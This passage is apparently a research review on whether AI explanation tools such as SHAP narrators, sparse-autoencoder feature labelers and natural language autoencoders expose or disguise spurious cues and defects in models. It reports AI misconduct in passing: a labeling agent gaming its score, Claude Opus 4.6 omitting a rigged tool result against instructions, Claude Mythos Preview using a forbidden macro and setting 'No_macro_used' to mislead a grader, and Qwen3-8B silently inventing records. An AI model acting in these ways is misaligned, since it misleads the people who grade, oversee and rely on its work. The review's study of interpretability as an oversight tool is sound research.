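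The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. However, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions without a SHAP table, and the study didn't test whether readers notice a spurious feature that an explanation mentions.

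*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP tables, but its readers were language models told to act as people with limited technical knowledge. The model being explained predicted a household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks. For 60 test weeks, the researchers replaced the past figures with values that made no sense for the season. In winter, for instance, they used values of roughly 35–50 kilowatt-hours, although the model's average prediction was 177. They then recalculated the predictions and SHAP values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote stories about the results, and the same two models judged whether each prediction was reliable.

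| | Judged unreliable without a story | Judged unreliable with a story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal weeks | 5% | 2% |
| Corrupted weeks | 30% | 15% |

The stories made the judges half as likely to detect corrupted weeks, even though the judges could still see all the figures. But the stories also reduced false alarms on normal weeks, so the judges seem to have become more trusting in general rather than worse at telling the two kinds of week apart.

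Lukassen and colleagues tentatively describe this as rationalization, because the narrators presented the misleading attributions as if they made sense. The prompt had asked how much confidence the user could place in the forecast, so the stories could have included a warning. But the researchers didn't publish a count of warnings or excuses in the stories, so the narrators may have explained the strange figures away or simply not mentioned that they were strange.

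In the study's four other tasks, such as estimating the size of the forecast's error, the stories changed accuracy by between −3 and +5 percentage points, and none of these changes was significant. In one task, the judges' confidence rose from 3.81 out of 5 without a story to 3.95 with the right story and 3.90 with a story about the wrong week. Both increases were small, and the one for the wrong story was only borderline significant.

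Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before the story when the inputs look unlike the training data. This would probably work for the corrupted weeks, but it wouldn't help with the form version, because version 2 was common in the lender's training data.

The closest evidence on expert readers comes from the Singapore bank OCBC, where three analysts review accounts that a classifier flags as possibly laundering money for fraudsters. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bank's narrator, which receives the ten most important features and has to identify red flags that explain the risk score. The analysts reported that the stories helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. This somewhat supports the idea that experts use stories critically, although the paper doesn't report how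 often an analyst rejected a feature as irrelevant.

The analysts also valued the stories for pointing out non-financial red flags they might not normally monitor. They may have been learning real warning signs from the classifier, but an expert who learns from a story which features are suspicious has little basis for objecting when one of them is an artifact.

In one sample story, the narrator wrote that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and that this, together with a recent rise in activity, could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since the number of days since birth was the classifier's most influential feature overall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using age risks discrimination. If the figure was the customer's age, the narrator presented a questionable feature as a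 standard sign of fraud, and the analyst who read the story had no way to know that the feature was questionable.

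## Labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Unlike the bank's narrator, which had to explain why each feature pointed to fraud, a labeler only has to name what a unit responds to, so it has little reason to rationalize. The unit may be a neuron (one of the model's own small components) or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The labeler can still leave out a spurious cue, or give the cue a name that sounds like part of the task. This matters when someone uses the labels to decide which units to keep.

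### The labeling pipeline

OpenAI introduced this kind of labeling in 2023. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token (a word or part of a word) of other passages. The explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

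This scoring method is too slow for autoencoders with millions of units. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a cheaper pipeline that can write a million labels for about $200:

1. Run the subject model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each unit is active.
2. For each unit, select 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and mark the tokens that activate the unit.
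3. Have a language model read the excerpts and write a label for what they share.
4. Have a language model use the label to make predictions about other excerpts, and score the label by how many are right.

For example, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, shows excerpts with the marked phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A sensible label would be "idioms".

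The last step usually takes one of two forms. In detection, the scorer sees whole excerpts and has to pick the ones that activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees excerpts with some tokens marked and has to pick the ones in which the right tokens are marked. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can therefore score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

In an early version of detection, EleutherAI used 50 excerpts that activated the unit and 20 random ones that did not. It scored labels by balanced accuracy:

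score = ½ × (share of activating excerpts accepted + share of other excerpts rejected)

Suppose a unit responds to "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it fits all 50 activating excerpts. Even if one of the 20 random excerpts contains "stop", the label scores ½ × (100% + 95%) = 97.5%. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and if half of the activating excerpts contain "won't", it scores only 75%. Random excerpts therefore do little to show that a label is too broad. A contrast case such as "I can't stop" would show this, but few random excerpts contain one.

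The choice of excerpts in the second step also affects the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the most strongly activating excerpts were often concise and accurate for those excerpts but didn't fit the rest. Sampling evenly from strong and weak activations could make labels too vague.

Some units are also hard to describe from input text. One unit that Paulo and colleagues studied makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active. Its label had a detection score of only 0.6.

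### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the pipeline has found something the subject model learned. They used Pythia, a family of open language models. They replaced the weights of trained models with random numbers that had the same average and spread, trained sparse autoencoders on the results, and labeled 100 units from each autoencoder. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word's input was different each time it appeared.

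In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Randomized versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the test distinguished them from the trained versions.

These results don't show that the explainer invented its labels for random networks. A random network still turns the same word into the same internal pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a unit that responds to "return", and "the word 'return'" would be a correct label for it. This seems to be roughly what happened, because units in the randomized models tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, units in later layers were less tied to particular tokens.

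The score measures how well a label predicts when a unit is active. It doesn't show that the model learned the unit or that the unit affects any answer. The labels failed in the control, which had no stable pattern to find, so fuzzing seems able to detect a label that describes nothing.

The control comes close to testing whether labelers prefer coherent stories, since the labeler was given evidence with no pattern in it. However, the scores don't show whether it named a pattern anyway or reported none. The experiment also involved no task and no defect, so it can't show whether a labeler would rationalize a defect or miss it.

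### An audit of 50 labels

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the pipeline, to label the first 50 units of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They then judged each label by hand, using criteria such as whether it covered most of the unit's activity and was short enough to use.

Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed. With a sample this small, the true failure rate for such units could be from about 26% to 52%.

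| Failure | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the unit mainly affects the output | 7 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |

The audit had no category for labels that describe a defect as sensible, and its units came from a general-purpose model with no task for which a unit could be spurious. Its results therefore don't show that labelers never write such labels. In a classifier that relies on a shortcut, the first two kinds of failure could easily hide the shortcut, but by leaving the cue out of the label rather than describing it as sensible.

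The errors also don't tend to make units look more sensible than they are. Delphi's label for one unit attributed its activity to the preposition "on", but the unit responds to nouns related to television, so the label made it look less meaningful than it was. Another label was "short substrings", for a unit that responds to tokens ending in "u".

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that could test its labels on new text, and asked human experts to write labels using similar tools. The table compares the three on 27 units. The embedding score measures whether a label's text is more similar to activating excerpts than to other excerpts, without having a language model apply the label.

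| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Best score on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 unit |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 units |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 units |

The experts' labels scored worst, even though they followed the audit's criteria and covered exceptions and effects on the output. For one unit, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. For another unit, the expert recognized that it predicts a next word related to applications, and that label scored 55%. Delphi's label described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%.

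Parkhamchuk and Payne think qualifications confuse the scorer. The embedding scores support this, because the experts nearly tie with the others when no language model has to apply the label. But some of the experts' labels may have been poor. One scored 30.5% on detection, well below chance, so it must have led the scorer to the wrong answer most of the time. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that this label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

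The agent learned to optimize its score. On one unit, it tested four theories, then stopped investigating and rephrased its label 45 times for a gain of 2%. It rarely used its tool for changing a unit's activity and observing the effect on the output, because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

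A developer who selects labels by how well they predict a unit's activity will probably not get warnings about shortcuts. The label "female pronouns, which should not matter here" predicts that activity no better than "female pronouns", and the extra words may confuse the scorer.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

People sometimes use descriptions of units to decide what is spurious. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the best-known method, SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in this data, so the classifier could learn gender, profession or both.

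The classifier used the internal activity of Pythia-70M. The researchers identified 67 autoencoder features that affected its answers. They looked at the text that activated each feature and the words it made more likely, judged 55 features irrelevant to the task, and removed those by setting their activity to zero.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

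| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without the 55 features people judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without the 55 features that most affected gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The human judges chose features without gender labels, and their choices worked at least as well as choices made with those labels. They in effect flagged 55 features, and the improvement suggests that most of these flags were sound, though it can't confirm each one. The judges had an advantage because they had built the data set and knew that gender was the shortcut. Marks and colleagues argue that SHIFT doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but this experiment didn't test it with judges who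 didn't know the shortcut.

A later method from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reached similar accuracy on the same task with fewer features, so there would be fewer to judge.

EleutherAI used Llama 3 70B to label the features that Marks and colleagues had found. One feature was active mostly on function words and punctuation, and Llama's output first described the preceding tokens as having no interesting pattern. But the prompt also listed words that the feature made more likely, such as "she", "her" and "herself", and Llama's revised explanation included female pronouns.

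Without that list, the label would have missed the shortcut, as happened with the output-related units in the audit. Llama's label also didn't describe a reassuring pattern when the text showed none. This is only one feature, but it suggests that labelers don't always make up a coherent explanation.

### A language model as the judge

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude saw the five passages that most activated each feature and the five words that the feature made most likely. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each of several concepts, such as "gender", "professor" and "nurse". A rating of 1 or higher counted as related.

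The researchers compared Claude's ratings with their own on 60 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If the ratings were yes-or-no and both raters answered "yes" half the time, these values would mean they agreed on 72% and 79% of the features. That level of agreement makes the ratings useful but far from reliable. The figures may also overstate Claude's reliability, since the researchers had adjusted the prompt after looking at examples where the ratings differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is old by now, and current models would probably do better.

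The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. Karvonen and colleagues observed that Claude tended to give a 0 to concepts that were related. The SHIFT pipeline removes features that seem unrelated to the intended concept, so it would remove a nursing feature that Claude scored 0 for "nurse". That error would treat a relevant feature as spurious, which is the opposite of accepting a shortcut as sensible context.

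The rubric does allow the opposite mistake, because a feature can score 1 if single tokens are distantly related to the concept's general field. So a feature for "she" that is active in a few hospital stories might count as related to nursing and stay in the classifier. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

The researchers had already chosen the intended concept, so Claude also didn't have to decide what was spurious. In the professor and nurse task, the classifier based on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender. Removing features raised its profession accuracy from 72% to 91% at best. The classifier based on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession, so the researchers made gender the intended concept and removed profession features instead, which raised its gender accuracy from 64% to 83%. A feature for nursing was therefore core in one experiment and spurious in the other,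 and Claude could not have determined which from the feature alone.

The best-known descendant of this experiment has no judge at all. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compare autoencoders on a set of tests that includes "spurious correlation removal". It measures how much of the lost accuracy the removal restores:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) ÷ (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

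For the human judges in the original experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. In SAEBench, however, a program chooses the features by how strongly they are associated with the unwanted concept. This is faster and cheaper, but it also means that the test, despite its name, provides no evidence about whether an explainer can recognize a spurious feature.

This test may not be a good way to evaluate autoencoders either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the test removed 500 features, scores fell as autoencoders received more training, which would suggest that an untrained one is better. Chanin recommends against using the test. Detection-style scores for labels were much more consistent from one run to the next, but Chanin couldn't check them against a known truth because the artificial features in that part of the study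 had no meaning in words.

### Whether the units are at fault

Defenders of labelers can reply that many units have no good label. SAEBench describes one cause, feature absorption. An autoencoder may have a feature for words that start with S that fails to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them, because more specific features activate on those words instead. The label "words that start with S" is then slightly inaccurate, but so is any other short label.

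Parkhamchuk and Payne found what they call weak evidence that the features limit the label scores. The best label by any method scored 91.6% on average for the five units whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7% for the five whose activity was most spread out. Their caution seems right for such small groups.

One remedy for a unit that responds to several unrelated things is to give it several labels. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for neurons and found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revising each label in response to its score raised the correlation between predicted and real activity by about 0.05–0.10.

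Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Several 2026 studies suggest that neurons are much easier to interpret than that. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features can.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for neurons with many unrelated jobs. According to the summary in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata claims that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

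The following month, an Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If these findings hold up, unclear neurons are a weaker excuse for poor automated labels. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that contributes "John" to the model's output both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but its output is simple. An existing automated label misses "John" because it describes only when the neuron is active.

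There are reasons for caution about the wider claim. Inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron has a good label, an auditor of a large model will have many more labels to read. In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions how much such results depend on the choice of prompts.

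That concern matters for defects because a neuron with one main role can also have a rare second one. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes a neuron that usually relates to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A label based only on the neuron's typical activity would leave out the tornadoes.

Labels should be more accurate for units that respond to only one thing, but that doesn't show whether a model should use those units for its task. A neuron that detects only the word "she" is easy to label, but it is still a shortcut in a classifier that predicts people's professions.

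### Agents that test competing labels

A labeler that can run experiments doesn't have to rely on typical activity. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested the hypothesis that a unit responded to recorded evidence rather than to video in general. It wrote sentences about music videos, and the unit did not activate. But the agent sometimes reached a correct label and then kept revising until it had a worse one.

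Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an agent that compares several possible labels for a unit. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 closely matched prompts that should not, and it measures the unit's response to all 24. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them for a few rounds. If quite different labels do equally well, it reports that the unit has several meanings instead of choosing one.

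A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of units with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the original label was ranked against as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. The agent also wrote the test prompts, so if it misunderstood a unit, its prompts may not have exposed the mistake.

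A single example is more persuasive. One unit's original label was about expressing knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting. After testing with contrast prompts, all four revised labels included informal French, and the original ranked last. The unit was responding largely to a surface cue, the language of the text, and the labeler had replaced it with a sensible topic. This was a miss rather than a rationalization, because the original label didn't mention French at all.

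The same approach should work for shortcuts if the prompts separate the shortcut from the task. For the profession classifier, an agent would need biographies of men and women in both professions. A unit that responds to women in both professions but not to men is tracking gender, whatever its original label. To flag the unit, the agent would also have to know that the classifier is supposed to recognize professions. The agent MAIA had likewise been told what to look for when it succeeded in sorting dog units from background units.

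Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label a feature without example texts, using only the feature's direction, which is the pattern that the feature adds to the subject model's activity. They argue that a label based on example texts describes what the texts have in common, which may not be what the feature represents. Labels from their main version agreed with existing labels for 52–56% of features sampled from across the autoencoder.

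The existing labels also served as the training data, though, and they came from the texts that activated each feature most. Meng and colleagues kept only labels whose example texts shared a coherent pattern. This removed bad labels, but it left the model training mostly on features with a clear pattern. The model may therefore have learned to describe a clear pattern even for features that don't have one.

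## Models trained to put activations into words

SAEVerbalizer learned from labels that other models had written. A natural language autoencoder needs no labels, because it tests a description by trying to rebuild the subject model's internal state from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026).

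### A round trip through English

The method reads one activation at a time, meaning the list of numbers inside a language model at a particular layer and token. It uses two more language models, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

1. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word and writes four or five short snippets describing it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those snippets and tries to reproduce the activation.
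3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and adjusts the verbalizer to favor descriptions that led to a small error.

The error is the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. Researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guesses the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70, or 70%. Anthropic's systems for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

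The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation as input, so the researchers gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After the warm start alone, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style it had learned. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as their scores rose.

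Claude saw the text but not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" by asking what the model must be thinking about. The guesses probably describe how a competent model would process the text. If the subject model relied on some stray cue instead, the summary would usually leave it out. The main training could correct this only if mentioning the cue helps the reconstructor.

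### What the score rewards

This objective does not require a description to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description only has to identify the activation. In their example, a description first says that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", then says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation, in which case the second part could be false or missing with little effect on the score.

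A rationalization would appear in the second part. If a model copies a professor's answer from the prompt, the description "The prompt gives a professor's answer" might be enough to rebuild the activation. The verbalizer could then add "and the model weighs it as expert evidence" or "and the model copies it without checking", and the score would be nearly the same either way.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. If a verbalizer always swapped the words "ship" and "water", and the reconstructor swapped them back, the reconstruction score would not change, but the descriptions would mislead human readers. Even a high score therefore can't establish what a person will learn from the text.

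### Which claims hold up

To see how often the descriptions were wrong, the Anthropic team ran its system for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into claims and checked them against the text. About 64% of claims about themes matched the text, compared with 28% of claims about entities and 24% of claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a source the text did not mention.

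True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim related to the text hurt it more than removing an unrelated one. The deletion results were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld add that one would expect this ordering if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, whether or not the claim is true.

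All of these checks cover claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the original, rather than claims about the model's thinking, which are the ones that could rationalize a defect. Recurrence may be a poor guide to whether claims about the model's thinking are true, because the same verbalizer describes neighboring tokens from similar activations and could repeat a mistaken but sensible account of the model's reasoning as easily as a true one. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

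Training doesn't seem to reduce false claims, whose rate stayed roughly flat in the Claude systems. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the procedure on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. In four systems that Anthropic had released for open models, the input text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims.

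Those descriptions were still useful. A language model given only a description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates about 97–99% of the time. In one example, the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind a stage name. The verbalizer correctly said the passage was about someone's real name, but invented three wrong ones. Errors like this are confabulations, but they don't make the subject model look more sensible than it is.

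In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones. A short phase of this at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the reward throughout training made them vague and hedged. Vague descriptions contain fewer false claims but can omit the cue an auditor needs to see, so too much of this reward might replace confabulations with omissions.

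### Replies in the wrong language

The best evidence that these descriptions can expose a defect comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian.

The user mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". An explainer that favored sensible context could easily have instead described the model as inferring a Russian speaker from the mention of vodka.

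They then searched for the names of languages in the descriptions of five conversations that ended in switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model appeared to have fixated, because of spurious cues, on the idea that the user's first language was not English.

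Since the fixation usually appeared before any reasonable cue, the researchers suspected that it came from the training data. Someone might have translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers looked for such pairs in the training data and found them.

This counts against the claim that explainers disguise defects. The verbalizer revealed a spurious inference and did not replace it with a better reason. It apparently didn't flag the inference as a fault, since the researchers supplied that judgment. In the terms used for the shipyard's classifier, this was a description without judgment, and it led a knowledgeable reader to the defect.

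The case is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose which cases to publish and the fault was already obvious from the replies. The descriptions only helped to find its cause. The account of a model that believes its user is Russian is also a tidy story, since a model could learn to produce Russian after certain cues without representing anything about the user. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to two of the paper's other cases, where the researchers infer beliefs about rewards and about being tested. The language case may therefore involve a preference for coherence, but the coherent story revealed the defect.

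### An unreported tool result

In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 an arithmetic question whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The system prompt explained that users couldn't see tool outputs, but it also told the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the tool's result.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect. The model may therefore have innocently trusted its own arithmetic and noticed the mismatch only as it wrote the answer, or it may have knowingly hidden the tool's result from the user.

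Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the innocent reading because the references to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave the answer. If the model had been planning to deceive, the references would have appeared at earlier tokens as well. This choice also fits the team's general practice of giving less weight to claims that don't recur.

The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active from the original problem onward, and the model drew on its own answer more strongly than on the tool's. This is good evidence that the model calculated 491 in advance. It is little evidence about intent, because a model that meant to hide the discrepancy would also need its own answer ready.

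The timing argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the verbalizer reads only one layer and might miss a plan that the model represents elsewhere. The researchers would learn more from a contrast test in which they tell the model that the user can see the tool's output, then check whether it mentions the disagreement. Either way, the model did not follow its instruction to report the result accurately.

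Here the verbalizer's wording was the more damaging account, and the people reading the descriptions chose a more charitable one. They may well have been right. But readers can still rationalize what a verbalizer produces, and rules about which claims to discount give them some freedom to explain away an awkward claim.

Verbalizers produced unflattering descriptions in other cases too. Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro despite an instruction not to, and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The descriptions treated the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it made something up without saying so. Some descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered this kind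 of warning only about 1% of the time.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the descriptions sound sensible, that may come from Claude's summaries. In the summer of 2026, researchers tested the influence of the warm start in a study of Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues and Denamganaï both cite. They used Anthropic's training code with a fifth of the usual documents and changed only the text Claude wrote.

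In the first version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reconstruction training. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage throughout each summary. The affection took longer to disappear, but by the end only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage, neither affectionately.

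For the third version, the researchers told Claude to write only false statements related to the text. The table compares the result with a normal warm start. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether claims were plausible, which here means accurate about the text.

| | Normal start | False start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained from Claude's summaries | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained after reconstruction training | 70% | 68% |
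| Plausible claims before reconstruction training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, but the one with the normal start made about ten times as many plausible claims. Most of that difference must come from the warm start, because reconstruction training made the normal system's claims less plausible and the other system's only slightly more plausible.

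The researchers offer two hypotheses for why false descriptions can work so well. The first is that a few true fragments account for most of their success. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when instructed to write falsehoods. In a side experiment, a system that started from only the last paragraph of each summary, which covers the final token, still explained 67% of the variance.

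The second is that the false claims form a kind of code. If Claude invents one sort of falsehood about cooking and another about sports, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. Denamganaï looked for private codes in two of Anthropic's released systems by giving their descriptions to a reconstructor from a different system. The substitute did as well as the original reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B but worse for Gemma-3-12B, so some codes may exist. But both systems had normal warm starts, so this doesn't test the hypothesis directly.

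The three versions suggest which kinds of reassuring language could survive. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and the Carthage sentence took up space without helping to distinguish between activations. Routine praise, such as calling every cue "sensible", would probably disappear for the same reason. A false reason that varies with the text could persist, because it helps the reconstructor identify the activation.

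These results come from one small and fairly old model with limited training data. The system for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims, although it explained only about 61% of the variance. A larger system might therefore depend less on its warm start, but nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale. The study measured how accurately the claims described the text, so it shows how confabulations can persist, but not that any of them excused a defect.

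### When the cause is known

Individual cases can't show how often a verbalizer leaves out the cue behind an answer. Denamganaï measured this by adapting the hint test that Chen and colleagues used on chains of thought. For both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect the hint's influence. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, so these were misses rather than rationalizations.

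The descriptions were also little help in telling true accounts from false ones. In another test, a language model ranked a true account of a conversation against fluent accounts with one or two false claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the model scored 92–100% when it read the conversation. When it read only the descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma.

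Bazzani and Mossing ran a different hint test on Qwen3-8B. The task was to tell whether a wrong answer was due to a misleading hint or to ordinary confusion. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is evidence that activations sometimes do contain this information and the verbalizer omits it, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

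Hints are artificial, but Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected cues that models had picked up by themselves. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. The names were a spurious cue, because they don't affect what the code does.

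The researchers then asked an agent to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. Verbalizers have helped auditing agents find a planted objective, but here their descriptions gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. An engineer would see parameter names and the range mentioned, and would have to guess the connection. Because the descriptions so rarely stated a cause, they had little opportunity to present a spurious one as sensible.

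## Audits of models with planted behaviors

In the hint experiments, researchers knew which cue had changed an answer and checked whether a description mentioned it. An audit is harder because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. One group of researchers trains a hidden behavior into a language model, and the auditor investigates the model and reports what is wrong. The first group can grade the report because it knows what the behavior is.

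The auditor has to flag a problem with the model as a whole, not just explain one feature or reply. It can dismiss many odd replies as harmless and still succeed if it recognizes the problem in a later one. But if it never notices what the replies have in common, it can fail even after describing each one accurately.

### The blind auditing game

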